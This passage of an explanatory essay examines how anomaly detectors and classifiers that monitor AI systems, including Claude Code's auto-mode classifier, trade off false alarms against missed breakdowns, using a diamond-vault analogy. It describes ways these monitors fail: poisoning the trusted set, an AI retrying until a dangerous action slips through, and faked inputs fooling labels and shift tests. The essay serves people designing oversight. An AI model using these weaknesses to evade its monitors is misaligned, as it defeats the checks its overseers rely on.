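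Tired reviewers could also do lasting harm by letting breakdowns into the trusted set. If they approved 86.4% of the breakdowns they saw, as Anthropic's testers did, about eight a day would enter the set. Even though these would be a tiny share of the cases added, the detector would begin to learn that they are normal. Axelsson listed a deliberate version of this as a weakness of self-learning anomaly detectors, in which an attacker gradually teaches the system that an attack is ordinary behaviour. Operators could reduce the risk by requiring a second reviewer before any case becomes trusted, and by keeping records that let them remove cases later.

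### Choosing plans that raise no alarm

ARC suggests that if an AI can propose several plans, operators can skip the flagged ones without reviewing them. A false alarm then loses only the difference in value between the flagged plan and the next best one. Similarly, when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Keeping each loss small matters because even a low false alarm rate adds up. At 0.4% per action, assuming independent errors, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

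The method fails when every useful plan is new, as with Xu's meteor. It also gives an AI repeated chances to find the detector's mistakes. If each dangerous attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three will succeed 43% of the time. The real figure could be lower, since a detector that blocks one attempt will probably block similar ones. Claude Code limits these attempts by returning to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

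### Checking only high-stakes decisions

Another option is to check only the cases where a breakdown would do serious harm. Suppose these are one in a hundred of the million daily cases and include all ten breakdowns. The detector that wrongly flags 5% would then raise about 500 false alarms instead of 50,000, and one alarm in 54 would be real. To make half the alarms real, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher than the rate needed when every case is checked.

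Claude Code already does this to some extent. Its classifier checks commands that run programs or reach outside the project, but it skips file reads, because they change nothing, and edits inside the project, because users can review and undo them. This is probably the most useful of these remedies for current systems, because it is often easier to tell how much damage an action could do than whether the AI has a good reason for it.

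The stakes can be hard to judge because an AI could cause serious harm through a series of small steps or a command that looks routine. Many Claude Code users had written rules that let any Python program run without approval, which allows almost anything. Auto mode suspends such rules because they would let some of the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. The classifier's miss rate also matters more when the stakes are high, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

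### Testing only for harmful shifts

All of these remedies accept that the detector reacts to harmless changes. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a test that ignores them in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2021). It monitors the model's error rate directly and raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

U is an upper confidence limit on the model's original error rate, and L is a lower confidence limit on its error rate since deployment. If U is 5% and operators tolerate an increase of two percentage points, the alarm goes off once L exceeds 7%. These limits remain valid however often people check them, so daily monitoring does not make a false alarm more and more likely. Bluer lamps in the vault would change every picture without setting off the alarm, as long as the model's answers stayed correct.

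The other detectors lack this selectivity, but achieving it requires the right answers for at least some of the new cases. The method is also meant for changes that affect many cases. Ten new breakdowns in a million raise the error rate by only 0.001 percentage points, far below any practical tolerance. If people label 1,000 random cases a day, a day's sample has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

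Needing labels is a more basic problem when people cannot judge the outcome. If a thief feeds the monitor a picture of the diamond and the owner labels cases by looking at the monitor, she will mark the answer "safe" as correct. The measured error rate stays at zero as long as the trick works. If somebody later opens the vault, the new label can help, but it may come too late to recover the diamond.

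In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg and colleagues avoid labelling new cases by training classifiers to fit the known data but contradict the deployed model on the new cases. If the classifiers do this easily, the test raises an alarm, but the deployed model may still be right, which makes the alarm false. The test can also miss a real problem. If a picture faked to hide a theft looks exactly like a trusted one to all the classifiers, they cannot fit the trusted cases and still contradict the deployed model on the fake, so the test misses the theft.

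A better substitute would need its own source of evidence about the diamond, such as a sensor the thief can't reach. Even a perfect sensor would not supply a label for the rebuilt diamond that both the jeweller and the heir accept.
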